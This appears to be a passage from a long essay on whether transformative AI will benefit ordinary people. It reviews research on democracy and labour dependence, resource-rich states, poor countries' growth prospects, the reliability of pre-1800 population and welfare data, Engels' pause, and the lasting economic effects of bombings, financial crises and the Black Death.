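Democracies might nevertheless survive through habit and law long after the conditions that produced them have gone. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, says people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) examines evidence from 1920 to 2019 and finds that rich democracies rarely collapse and that even determined demagogues have struggled to end competition between parties. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, estimates a far lower risk of breakdown in the United States than in any democracy that has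 failed.

These findings are a reason to doubt that rights would disappear quickly. But every rich democracy in the data still needed its people to work, so the studies can't show whether wealth or an educated, indispensable workforce protects democracy. *Why Democracies Survive* attributes much of the stability to economic development, which usually brings both.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways a loss of influence can feed on itself, but Jedlička finds no account of people noticing and pushing back. He expects serious conflict to begin earlier, because people react to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has done. Similarly, a bank can fail because customers who fear its collapse all withdraw their money.

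Jedlička is right that a society is unlikely to lose its power without resisting. Whether that resistance works could depend on when it happens, since a general strike is a serious threat only while employers still need workers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends leaving most work on the problem until later, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. If the dependence argument is correct, though, people would also lose much of their bargaining power by waiting.

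### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already depend little on their people's labour because they can sell oil. Kulveit and colleagues use these "rentier states" as evidence that governments listen less to their citizens when they don't need to tax them. A state with oil money can also buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The name comes from the resource curse, the hypothesis that countries rich in natural resources tend to have less democracy, development and civil liberty.

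*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly well off by world standards. The mistake matters because these two countries suggest that a government can give people a comfortable life without giving them much power. Kulveit and colleagues call a similar outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich in absolute terms but lose influence, and distinguish it from "absolute disempowerment", in which people would struggle to meet even basic needs.

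Norway is the usual counterexample. It is a democracy that puts its oil profits into a national fund, and *Resolving the automation paradox* says this plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy, so neither case shows that oil changed a country's form of government. Venezuela is more worrying because it held competitive elections for about four decades from 1958 while relying on oil exports, but later became an autocracy. These few cases suggest that democracy can survive with oil money, but can also fail after decades of doing so.

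Even the richest oil state is only a partial test, because it still needs people to staff its ministries and command its army, and most of its people could work if the oil ran out. AI might remove these remaining forms of dependence on people too. But oil comes from a few places that a government can easily control, while AI profits could be spread across many companies and shareholders. The comparison is most worrying for countries where a few firms, or the state itself, end up with most of the profits.

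### Countries that export cheap labour

The dependence argument also applies between countries. *AI could keep poor countries poor* reports that every country with sustained rapid growth since 1950 relied on exports made with cheaper labour. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* gives the example of South Korea, whose workers could make goods for a fraction of their cost in rich countries and whose GDP per person had reached $33,000 by 2020.

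Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, argues that this route will probably stop working for most countries. He takes transformative AI as given and describes something close to the worst case, in which poor countries face three problems:

- **Exports.** Rich countries with robot-staffed factories can undercut them in most labour-intensive goods. Poor countries then lose the foreign currency that pays for imported machines, demanding customers who push local firms to improve, and a market much larger than their own.
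- **Investment.** Rapid growth in rich countries attracts money that might have gone to poor ones, and makes it more expensive for poor countries to borrow.
- **The kind of work that AI does first.** The United States has large legal, financial and research industries that gain from AI for office work. Most people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo work in agriculture, and better legal advice will not build roads or grow food.

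Together these could trap a country in poverty, because low investment keeps production low, which leaves little to invest the next year. People would still get some benefits, such as better medicines and free chatbots on their phones. Proenca thinks poor countries can escape the trap by helping their own firms acquire AI-powered machines. He argues against relying on a national fund that buys shares in foreign AI companies, or on money that workers abroad send home.

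Poor countries lose out in absolute terms only if AI slows their own growth. Suppose a poor country has a twentieth of the income of a rich one and grows by 6 percent a year. If the rich country grows by 2 percent, the poor one catches up in about 78 years. If the rich country speeds up to 5 percent, catching up takes more than 300 years, but people in the poor country are no poorer in any year than they would have been. The threats to exports and investment, which could slow that growth, therefore matter more than the widening gap.

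AI would not be the only cause, because industrialising was already getting harder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Convergence* (November 2026) says many poor countries now have no clear way to industrialise. Rodrik once called manufacturing an imperative for them, but in *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic* (2026) he expects attempts to copy East Asia to produce, at best, a few modern factories while most workers remain in unproductive jobs.

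Rodrik would instead raise productivity in services that employ many people and mostly cannot be traded across borders. Foreign robots cannot easily take these jobs, so the jobs are safer from the competition Proenca fears. But these services bring in little foreign currency, and a country that follows Rodrik's advice would still need exports to pay for the machines Proenca recommends. *What can poor countries sell in the AI age* suggests safaris, cocoa and geothermal energy, which depend more on a country's land and climate than on cheap labour.

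## How far the long-run data on well-being can be trusted

All four views rely on figures for income, population and life expectancy before 1800, and most of those figures are estimates. Some countries began taking modern censuses in the late eighteenth century, but most had none until the nineteenth. For earlier dates, historians infer the figures from records of wages, prices, births and deaths, and rely on assumptions where those records are missing.

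| | Someone recorded it | Historians infer it | Historians assume it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | National censuses, from the late 18th century | England back to 1541, from births and deaths | Most countries before 1500 |
| Income | Day wages and prices in the accounts of monasteries and other large institutions | Yearly earnings, from day wages and a guess at days worked | That most people elsewhere lived near subsistence |
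| Life expectancy | Sweden, from the 18th century | Prehistoric people, from skeletons or from present-day hunter-gatherers | Most of the period in between |

### How to count people who left no records

Errors in population figures also distort estimates of income per person. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, traced most of the ancient population figures that economists use to a single book, the 1978 *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular atlases, and Richard Jones. The economist Angus Maddison, whose database of historical GDP is a standard source, copied many of his pre-1500 population figures from that book.

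McEvedy and Jones were frank about how little they knew. They wrote that they had nothing to go on for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, and then gave figures for it anyway. Guinnane worked out how they filled such gaps:

- They picked round growth rates. In 35 percent of countries, the population doubles between the years 1 and 1000.
- They copied one country from another. Afghanistan has half as many people as Iran in every year before 1900.
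- They judged how many people a country's economy could probably support.
- They preferred totals that lay on a smoothly rising curve, and defended their world total for the year 1 partly on that ground.

The last two methods make some uses of the data circular. Researchers cannot use a population figure as evidence about the economy if it came from an opinion about the economy, or test whether history followed a curve by using a total chosen to fit that curve.

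Rounding alone can make population growth rates uncertain. McEvedy and Jones's atlas gives Portugal 900,000 people in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, a rise of 39 percent. Even if their underlying estimates were perfect, their rounding means the rise could be anything from about 20 to 60 percent. More research doesn't always narrow the range of estimates much. After a century of work, estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico before Europeans arrived still run from 1.2 to 6.1 million.

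England has much better evidence. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield started from the census of 1841 and worked backwards, subtracting births and adding deaths, with rougher estimates for migration. They got as far as 1541. Guinnane compares their growth rates with those in the atlas:

| Period | Atlas, growth per year | Wrigley and Schofield, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% | 0.50% |
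| 1650–1700 | 0.26% | −0.07% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

McEvedy and Jones's atlas does not show a half-century in which England's population stopped growing. Over those fifty years, the two growth rates lead to populations 18 percent apart, even though England is one of the countries for which McEvedy and Jones had the most sources.

### When growth began in England

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used the better English data to estimate productivity back to 1250. They needed only wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series for the period. In the simplest version of their model,

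*log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population*

where α measures how far wages fall when more people have to work the same land. They estimated α from the Black Death, which killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives a value of 0.7. If the population later grows by 10 percent and wages hold steady, productivity must have risen by about 7 percent.

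Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved England's population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which would be very unlikely if productivity had grown much in the meantime. After that, wages and population rose together. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by 2 percent a decade until 1800 and by 5 percent a decade after 1810.

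Growth of 2 percent a decade adds up to about 10 percent over fifty years. The atlas's population error for 1650 to 1700 would be much larger than that.

The date when growth began is reasonably firm, though the simple model leaves about a one-in-four chance that it was after 1680. The size of the later speed-up is much less certain. In the simple model, productivity grows by 19 percent a decade after 1810, but this falls to 5 percent when the model includes capital and allows for coal and steam making land less important. Output is the same in both versions, which differ only in how much of its growth is attributed to productivity. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it almost doubled between 1500 and 1850. Given this much disagreement among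 specialists about England, estimates for ancient Persia deserve very little weight.

### What nobody wrote down

Historians have no usable record of some of the things people care about most. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Karnofsky looked for trends in sixteen aspects of a good life between the start of farming, around 10,000 BCE, and 1800. He listed the trend as "unknown" for eight of them, including mental health, friendship, job satisfaction and the treatment of children. He also found estimates of the number of enslaved people too rough to show a trend. Muehlhauser's six measures therefore cover the parts of life that historians can estimate, and the missing parts could have moved in the opposite direction.

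Karnofsky's best guess is that life got noticeably worse when people took up farming. He thinks at least half of earlier humans lived in nomadic bands with little formal hierarchy. Farmers lived in settled societies with permanent rulers, often with slavery, and perhaps with twice the rate of violent death. He looked for benefits that might have made up for this and found no clear ones. Children died at about the same rate as before. Men averaged roughly 1.60 to 1.68 metres before farming and 1.64 to 1.69 metres in later Europe, so the later Europeans were probably not eating much better. Incomes seem to have risen at some point before the year 1, in the sense that people had larger buildings and better tools, but Karnofsky can't tell whether this improved the average life.

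He says new evidence could quickly change his mind. Skeletons suggest that prehistoric people had a life expectancy of about 20 years, while that of present-day hunter-gatherers is about 35, similar to that of Swedes in the eighteenth century. If the skeletal estimate is right, health improved slowly through most of history and farming looks better. Researchers who study hunter-gatherers doubt the estimate because it implies a death rate at age 45 more than seven times that of hunter-gatherers today. Many people before farming may also have lived in settled villages with chiefs and slaves, as on the Pacific coast of North America, in which case they had less to lose from the switch to farming.

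If Karnofsky is right, the shift to farming, one of the two transitions used to define transformative AI, made the average person worse off, and people did not clearly recover until after the Industrial Revolution. Farming was still a great economic success because it fed many more people, though it did not feed each of them better. So we could correctly predict that AI will bring a third transition and still not know whether it will be good for people. Two cases are too few to estimate the odds, and the reasons for the loss are probably a better guide. One common explanation is that settled people could accumulate wealth, which allowed a few of them to rule the rest. AI could have a similar effect if a few owners collect most of its profits.

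### Was nearly everyone destitute before 1800?

In a widely shared chart that the psychologist Steven Pinker made famous, about 90 percent of humanity lived in extreme poverty in the early nineteenth century. Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, give three reasons to distrust it:

- For years before 1981 it relies on GDP, which misses much of what people grew or gathered for themselves. If a landowner replaces a village's food crops with cotton, GDP can rise while the villagers go hungry.
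- Its poverty line of $1.90 a day depends on prices across the whole economy, although poor people spend most of their money on food, fuel and shelter.
- It begins in 1820, after three centuries of conquest, slavery and enclosure, so it can't show whether people had been better off earlier.

Sullivan and Hickel prefer a measure that economic historians call the welfare ratio:

*welfare ratio = a labourer's yearly wage / yearly cost of basic goods for a family of four*

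The basic goods are about 2,000 calories a day for each person and a little cloth, fuel and lighting. In the European cities with data, unskilled labourers usually earned enough to keep the ratio above 1, except during famines, wars and epidemics. Sullivan and Hickel also cite the economic historian Robert Allen, who estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of English people were below a basic-needs line in 1688. His figure for India in 1810, which comes from a single region, is 23 percent.

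Their much bolder claim is that capitalism made people poorer for centuries. They date its rise in Europe to between 1450 and 1640, when wages fell steeply. Europeans born in the 1850s were shorter than Germans and Poles of the sixteenth century, and western Europe had 61 famine years in the seventeenth century, up from 16 in the fifteenth. They say lasting progress began in the 1880s in north-west Europe and in the mid-twentieth century in most other places, and they credit it to labour movements, anti-colonial movements and public services.

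*More on Degrowth*, Koyama's September 2026 reply, accepts that wages fell but attributes this to the population's recovery from the Black Death. Only London and Florence have figures before 1425, and the Florentine ones are partly interpolated. London's lowest wages in the series came in the early fourteenth century, before the plague. Koyama adds that the argument depends on when capitalism began. If it began in 1800, for example, wages fell before capitalism existed.

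Koyama is right that population caused the fall in wages, at least in England. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute nearly all of the change in English wages before 1600 to population alone. Sullivan and Hickel had already argued that the economic system also shaped population, but they would need to show that a different system would have prevented the fall.

Koyama's other argument is weaker. He says wages rose in London and Amsterdam, where capitalism was developing fastest, and fell in southern Europe. But a worker in Amsterdam had to spend much more on heating and warm clothes than one in Italy. King's College London's *Global study reshapes understanding of historic wage gaps between nations* (2026) describes new estimates by Michail Moatsos and Pim de Zwart that account for these costs, using records from 86 markets. On these figures, England and the Low Countries pulled clearly ahead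 of the rest of Europe only from the mid-eighteenth century, not the early 1600s.

The claim that most workers could afford the basics depends more on how many days a year they worked than on the Black Death or the date of capitalism, neither of which affects it. Historians usually estimate a labourer's annual income by multiplying his daily wage by 250, a number Sullivan and Hickel admit is arbitrary. A welfare ratio of 1.2 falls to 0.96 if the labourer worked only 200 days. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal Wages?*, avoided the problem by using the pay of workers with annual contracts. They conclude that the usual method overestimates the medieval working year and underestimates the working year during the Industrial Revolution. If so, medieval labourers were poorer than their daily wages suggest, and growth began more than two centuries earlier than most historians think.

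The 90 percent figure is therefore probably wrong for England, and doubtful for much of western Europe. Evidence is scarcer elsewhere, and the recorded wages are mostly those of city labourers who worked for large institutions, a kind of job few people had in 1700.

### Engels' pause

Britain industrialised first and kept good records, so it offers the best evidence of how quickly ordinary people gain from a major economic transition. In 1845, Friedrich Engels wrote that factory owners were growing rich while workers were not. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that Engels was roughly right about the preceding decades. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

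| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wages, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

A chart with one point per century would not show that real wages grew more slowly before about 1840. By Allen's figures, they grew by an average of 0.9 percent a year between 1800 and 1900, which looks like steady progress. But someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 before the faster growth began. Those six decades take up 2 percent of the width of a chart that covers three thousand years.

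Allen attributes the pause to investment. New machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose, and owners reinvested them. Wages caught up after the middle of the century, once the country had built enough factories and equipment to match the new technology. Bouscasse and colleagues put more weight on population, which grew so fast that it held wages down even as productivity rose. Allen's explanation suggests that workers will eventually gain from AI, provided that the new capital still needs them. If population growth was the main cause, AI systems that compete with workers for jobs could hold wages down in the same way.

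Whether there was a pause, and how long it lasted, depends on the choice of wage series. Between 1780 and 1840, real wages rose by 12 percent in Charles Feinstein's series, which Allen used for that comparison, by 35 percent in Humphries and Weisdorf's, and by about 46 percent in Clark's. Newer estimates put the rise in output per worker at 38 percent, so on Clark's figures wages grew faster than output per worker. Feinstein thought living standards improved less than his wage figures suggest. After allowing for unemployment, family size and the costs of city life, he concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s, according to an abstract in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

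Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, kept Allen's wage figures but used better data for output. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose 44 percent and real earnings rose 27 percent, a much smaller gap than Allen's. Crafts also found that labour's share of national income hardly changed. Cotton cloth and other manufactures became cheaper relative to the food and housing that workers paid for, so wages kept up better with the value of what workers produced than with their cost of living. Profits took a growing share of income, mostly at the expense of landowners.

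Crafts thinks even slow wage growth was a good result. Britain's real wages rose by 12 percent between 1770 and 1820, although the population grew so fast that, by earlier patterns, wages should have fallen by about 25 percent.

The averages hide people who lost their livelihoods. Mechanised spinning made yarn plentiful, and British handloom weavers' weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms arrived, and by 1830 their pay had fallen back to 75 pence. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. The gains weavers had made by 1805 did not predict how mechanisation would later affect them.

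Commentators now use Engels' pause as a warning about AI. Atkinson (2025), in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, correctly objects that historians dispute the pause. He also suggests distrusting the idea because of its association with Engels, but that has no bearing on what workers earned. Crafts, too, warns against treating the period as a template for AI, because productivity grew slowly and there was little new income for anyone to capture. This is a fair objection to predicting another pause, but it doesn't show that wages would keep up if productivity grew quickly.

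### Manchester and Surrey

Wages also leave out how long people lived. Maw, in *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?*, gives life expectancy at birth around 1840:

| Place | Years | Years fewer than in rural Surrey |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 25 | 20 |
| Liverpool | 26 | 19 |
| Glasgow | 27 | 18 |
| Bristol | 29 | 16 |
| Leeds | 35 | 10 |
| Birmingham | 36 | 9 |
| London | 37 | 8 |
| Rural Surrey | 45 | – |

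The average lifespan in Manchester was 25 because so many children died there; adults typically lived longer. The city also offered better pay, since farm wages rose quickly in the industrial north after about 1770 and stagnated in the south. Families who moved north often earned more but had shorter lives.

Factories were not the only reason for low life expectancy in cities, since the ports of Liverpool and Bristol had lower life expectancy than industrial Leeds. *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*, a reply to the historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney, finds no robust evidence that urban life expectancy fell sharply between 1830 and 1850. Deaths among young children did rise, but they rose in the countryside too, and a deadlier form of scarlet fever was a major cause. National life expectancy was 41 in 1826 and 40 in 1850. It can stagnate like this even if every place is getting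 healthier, because people keep moving to the places where life expectancy is lowest.

The recorded heights of British men also fell during the Industrial Revolution, which suggests worse food or more disease in childhood. But most of the measurements are of army recruits or people who received poor relief. If better jobs drew healthier men away from the army, the average height of recruits would fall even if the population's did not.

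In *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, Gallardo Albarrán (2022) combined wages, life expectancy, working hours and inequality into one measure of welfare for England. Welfare fell by about 0.3 percent a year between 1760 and 1800. Life expectancy rose by five years, but wages fell, hours got longer and incomes became less equal. Between 1800 and 1850 welfare rose by 0.7 percent a year. At those rates, welfare was about 11 percent lower by 1800 and did not recover until around 1817. Allen dates the worst stagnation to after 1800, when this measure was rising, so even the timing of the bad decades is uncertain.

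The date at which ordinary people clearly gained also depends on the measure:

| Measure | Clear gains |
|---|---|
| Real wages in Britain (Allen) | From about 1840 |
| Combined welfare in England (Gallardo Albarrán) | Modest after 1800, large after 1850 |
| Labourers' wages in north-west Europe, compared with their 15th-century peak (Sullivan and Hickel) | 1880s |
| Height in Europe (Sullivan and Hickel) | 20th century |
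| Life expectancy of 60 in Britain (Maw) | 1920s |

### Which conclusions survive

Errors of this kind are too small to erase the improvement since 1800. World life expectancy in 2000 was almost double the highest of the usual estimates for ancient and medieval populations. Even if average income in 1800 were twice the estimate in the more cautious of De Long's two series, it would still have risen more than fourfold by 2000.

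The evidence that living standards were flat before 1800 is much weaker. English wages rose and fell for centuries, and estimates for most other places are flat partly because there is too little data to show any changes. The claim that ordinary people gained as soon as Britain industrialised is also weak. On most measures they waited decades to gain, and some never did.

More evidence could settle some of these disputes. Records of how many days people worked would help show how poor medieval labourers were and whether Engels' pause was real. Researchers could use wages and prices from Africa, Asia and Latin America to test whether England was typical, and Moatsos says the surviving sources are still skewed. Karnofsky found few studies of skeletons from the long period between the first farmers and 1300 CE, so archaeologists might still learn a good deal about health. Happiness and friendship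 left no such remains, so we may never know for certain whether farming made life worse.

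## Whether plagues, wars and depressions changed the trend

Muehlhauser judged by eye that none of the thirteen deadliest catastrophes on record had a lasting effect on human well-being. World averages over three thousand years are a poor way to check this, since a disaster could ruin one region for centuries and barely change them. Economists have run finer tests using bombed cities, long series of national accounts, and countries that lost people to plague and slavery. Most of the bombed places recovered, but after financial crises output usually stayed below its earlier trend. The Black Death may have put part of Europe on a higher trend.

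### Why a bombed economy catches up

The standard growth model, named after the economist Robert Solow, predicts that an economy will recover if a disaster destroys its capital but spares its people and their knowledge. One version is

*Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)*

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as buildings and machines, *L* is the number of workers and *A* is knowledge. The exponent of one third is capital's share of income. If bombs destroy half the capital, output falls by about 21 percent, because 0.5^(1/3) is about 0.79.

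The economy then grows faster than it did before. Suppose it used to produce 100 a year with capital worth 300, and grew by 2 percent a year. It invested 21, of which 15 replaced worn-out capital and 6 was new. After the bombing, people still invest 21 percent of their output, which is now 16.7. Only 7.5 of that goes on replacements, because there is half as much capital to wear out. The other 9.2 adds 6 percent to the capital stock in a single year, three times the usual rate. As capital builds up again, this advantage shrinks:

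| Years after the bombing | Output below its old path |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 30 | 5% |
| 50 | 2% |

If a disaster wiped out a fifth of *A*, output would drop by 20 percent immediately and eventually fall to 28 percent below its old path, because a poorer economy can maintain less capital. If a disaster killed half the workers but left the capital intact, output per worker would rise by 26 percent, and the gain would fade as the survivors let surplus buildings and machines wear out.

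We cannot use the model to test whether disasters change the long-run growth rate, because it assumes they don't. In the model, knowledge grows at a rate that does not depend on the economy.

### Japan, Vietnam and Laos

American bombing of Japan in the last months of the Second World War was an unusually clean test because it was sudden and brief and hit some cities far harder than others. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein compared the growth of 303 cities between 1940 and 1947 with their growth afterwards. They used deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the part of the wartime change that came from bombing. A coefficient of 0 would mean a bombed city never regained its lost share of Japan's population, and −1 would mean it regained the whole share.

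The coefficient was −1.05 by 1960. After allowing for the fact that some of the bombed cities may have been growing quickly before the war, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. So the typical city had returned to its prewar place within 20 years. Government spending contributed little to the recovery. The four cities with the heaviest destruction grew by 55 to 96 percent, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

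In most cities, people had fled and could come home. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are harder tests of whether cities recover, because the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8 percent of Hiroshima's population and at least 8.5 percent of Nagasaki's. Both still returned to their prewar growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer than other cities.

Davis and Weinstein credit lasting advantages of location, such as a river or a coast, but these may not be the whole explanation. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* finds that Hiroshima's flattened centre was the main business hub again within five years, and that the observed features of the site do not account for this. People may have rebuilt there because they expected everyone else to. The firebombing of Tokyo left modest inequalities between parts of the city that persisted for decades, according to Broadstreet's *Legacies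 of Wartime Destruction*, although the city as a whole recovered.

These results are about the relative size of cities, so the coefficients would be the same if the war had permanently made every Japanese city 30 percent smaller.

Vietnam was a harder test because it was so poor. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) adds a minimum level of consumption to the Solow model. People below that level consume everything they produce, so they cannot replace worn-out capital, and a heavily bombed district could stay poor permanently. Vietnam seemed a likely place to find such a poverty trap. Its income per person in 1976 was about the same as Burkina Faso's, and the United States had dropped at least three times the tonnage of bombs it used in all of the Second World War. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

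Miguel and Roland compared 584 Vietnamese districts to see whether bombing did lasting harm. Because generals do not choose targets at random, the researchers predicted how heavily each district was bombed from its distance to the 17th parallel, the border that foreign diplomats drew between North and South Vietnam in 1954. They found no robust harm to poverty rates, consumption, electricity, literacy or population density by 2002. Consumption was still somewhat lower in heavily bombed areas in the early 1990s, but then grew faster there. Extra state investment in those areas seems to have helped.

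The original study of the bombing of Vietnam had a mapping error that placed districts about two degrees too far north, which is a serious problem because the study depends on latitude. Miguel and Roland (2023) fixed the error in *Corrigendum to “The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam”* and report that their findings are largely unchanged.

Comparing districts also cannot show how the war affected Vietnam as a whole, which is a more serious limit. In 2005, income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. Miguel and Roland think Vietnam might have been much richer without the war, but they call this speculative because the three countries also differed in their policies and institutions.

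Laos did not recover in the same way. *Collateral Damage* (Valencia Caicedo and Riaño, 2020) divided the country into 2,216 squares, each ten kilometres across, and compared records of more than 1.6 million bombing missions with satellite images of lights at night, a common proxy for income. A one-standard-deviation increase in bombing was associated with about 9.3 percent lower GDP per person. Almost fifty years after the war, bombed areas were still poorer and were growing more slowly.

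The most likely reason is that about a third of the bombs did not explode when they fell, and these still injure people and contaminate farmland. The Solow model predicts recovery once the destruction stops, but in parts of Laos it continues. Unexploded bombs don't fully explain the contrast with Vietnam, which also has them. Miguel and Roland lacked good data on Vietnam's unexploded bombs, and its government put money into the places that needed rebuilding most.

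### Breaks in the national accounts

National accounts can show effects on a whole country that a comparison of its cities would miss. The statistical question is whether the effects of a shock fade. Output that follows a fixed trend line returns to it after a 5 percent loss, but output with what economists call a unit root has no fixed line to return to, so a loss this year lowers the forecast for every later year.

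In *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (2001) tested GDP and GDP per person in sixteen countries, using data that in most cases ran from the 1860s or 1870s to 1989. They let the trend line break twice, at whatever dates fitted best. They rejected a unit root, the hypothesis that shocks have permanent effects, in 24 of the 32 series, up from 16 in an earlier study that allowed only one break. This suggests that the effects of most shocks fade, but that one or two shocks in a century have lasting effects.

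Each of the sixteen countries had at least one break that coincided with a world war or the start of the Depression. In nine of them, including Germany, Japan, France and the United States, income fell by an average of about 22 percent at the first break. Growth slowed at a second break, after the Second World War. But most of the sixteen countries were growing faster at the end of the period than before their first break.

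The wars may have raised the growth rate by sweeping away interest groups that had blocked change, as the economist Mancur Olson argued. But rebuilding also produces fast growth for decades, and Ben-David and colleagues admit that no test on output alone can tell a new growth rate from a very long recovery. New technology could also have arrived at the same time. The estimated break dates can depend on which kinds of break the model allows. One of the breaks in American GDP is always 1929, but the other is 1942, 1955 or 1978. Other econometricians, using tests designed to work whether or not the trend breaks, found no evidence against a unit root.

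Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, tested the possibilities against each other with about 140 years of data:

| Best-supported pattern | Countries |
|---|---|
| One straight trend line | United States and Canada |
| Level shift, with the same growth rate afterwards | Three other members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries |
| Change in the growth rate | Seven OECD members and four Asian countries |

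So only two of the sixteen countries share the steady American trend that is usually cited as evidence that wars and depressions have no lasting effect. Neither had its cities bombed flat or its government overthrown in this period. People who study frontier growth could reply that the other countries were catching up with the United States, so their growth was bound to change. Papell and Prodan say such transitions do not drive their results, but that is hard to reconcile with the warning from Ben-David and colleagues. In any case, the tests date the changes but do not show what caused them.

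### Crises that destroy no buildings

Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found that output partly rebounded after civil wars but did not rebound significantly after financial crises, even though a banking crisis, unlike a war, doesn't destroy factories.

Their estimates cover 190 countries, and Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, list the lasting losses:

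| Type of crisis | Lasting loss of output |
|---|---|
| Balance of payments (a country runs short of foreign currency) | 5% |
| Banking | 10% |
| Both at once | 15% |

Using data from 1974 to 2012, they extend the finding to all types of recessions. After a recession, growth typically resumes, but output stays below its earlier trend.

Cerra and Saxena find that countries do not typically boom before a crisis. If they did, the pre-crisis path would be too high to sustain, and falling below it would be no real loss. Poor prospects may cause crises, rather than the other way round, but Cerra and Saxena say their results for financial crises hold up under different assumptions about which causes which.

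These are averages, and individual countries vary a lot. Sweden after 1991 and South Korea after 1997 regained their old growth rates but not the lost output. Turkey eventually returned to its old output trend after its 2000 crisis, and Mexico rose above its old trend after 1994. Japan and Thailand grew more slowly after their crises and kept falling further below their old trends.

The difference between wars and financial crises makes some sense in the Solow model. Extra investment can replace lost buildings. A financial crisis may instead cut spending on new products or break up firms that worked well, which is closer to a loss of knowledge. This is only an interpretation, since the crisis data don't show what was lost.

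A single depression may be invisible on a chart of several centuries, but repeated level shifts can look like a change in trend. Suppose a country grows by 2 percent a year but loses 10 percent of its output in a crisis every twenty years. After a century with five crises, it is 4.3 times as rich as at the start, instead of 7.2 times, and its average growth rate is about 1.5 percent. Cerra and Saxena think poor countries have not caught up with rich ones partly because their recessions are deeper and more frequent.

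### The Black Death

Plague reached Europe in 1347. In their survey of the research for the Journal of Economic Literature, Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama estimate that it killed about 40 percent of Europeans by 1352. Muehlhauser's figure of 9.7 percent is a share of the world's population. He also looked for the source of a much higher figure, the common claim of 200 million deaths. Every citation he could trace led back to a 1988 National Geographic article about fleas, which gave no source and had added together several pandemics that were centuries apart.

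Economically, the plague was almost the opposite of a bombing campaign, because it killed people but left their fields, tools and animals. Each survivor therefore had more land to work. In the model that Bouscasse and colleagues fitted to English data, halving the population raises wages by about 62 percent. Wages did not rise smoothly. The first years were chaotic, and in 1351 the English Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers to try to hold wages at their pre-plague level.

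English wages had fallen back to their 1300 level by 1630, so by that measure even this shock had a temporary effect, though it lasted almost three centuries.

The result is different for output per person, which grew 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652, or 32 percent in total. Both findings could be right if people in 1650 worked more days a year than their ancestors did, which would raise yearly output without raising daily pay. It is debatable whether this left the average English person better off.

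The plague's effect on serfdom differed by region. Serfs owed their lord labour and could not leave his land without permission. In western Europe, landlords who were short of workers had to compete for them, and serfdom had almost vanished from England by 1500. East of the Elbe, many landlords responded to the shortage by tying peasants more tightly to the land, and serfdom became harsher over the next two centuries. When workers are scarce, landlords have reason both to pay them more and to stop them from leaving. Historians have argued since the 1970s about why the outcomes differed. The strength of village communities and the power of the nobility, neither of which came from the plague, probably both mattered.

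Jedwab and his colleagues conclude that wages rose after the plague but stayed high only in some parts of Europe. They link the plague to the end of serfdom in the west, stronger states, weaker religious authority, and a shift of Europe's economic centre towards the north-west. In Spain the plague seems to have lowered income per person. Carlos Álvarez-Nogal and Leandro Prados de la Escosura, who estimated Spanish incomes for the period, point out that Spain already had plenty of land and few people, so losing more people brought little benefit and disrupted trade.

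The boldest claim comes from the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth. In a 2013 article, they argue that the Black Death moved Europe to a permanently higher level of income without any new technology. They think three things kept population growth from wiping out the survivors' high wages:

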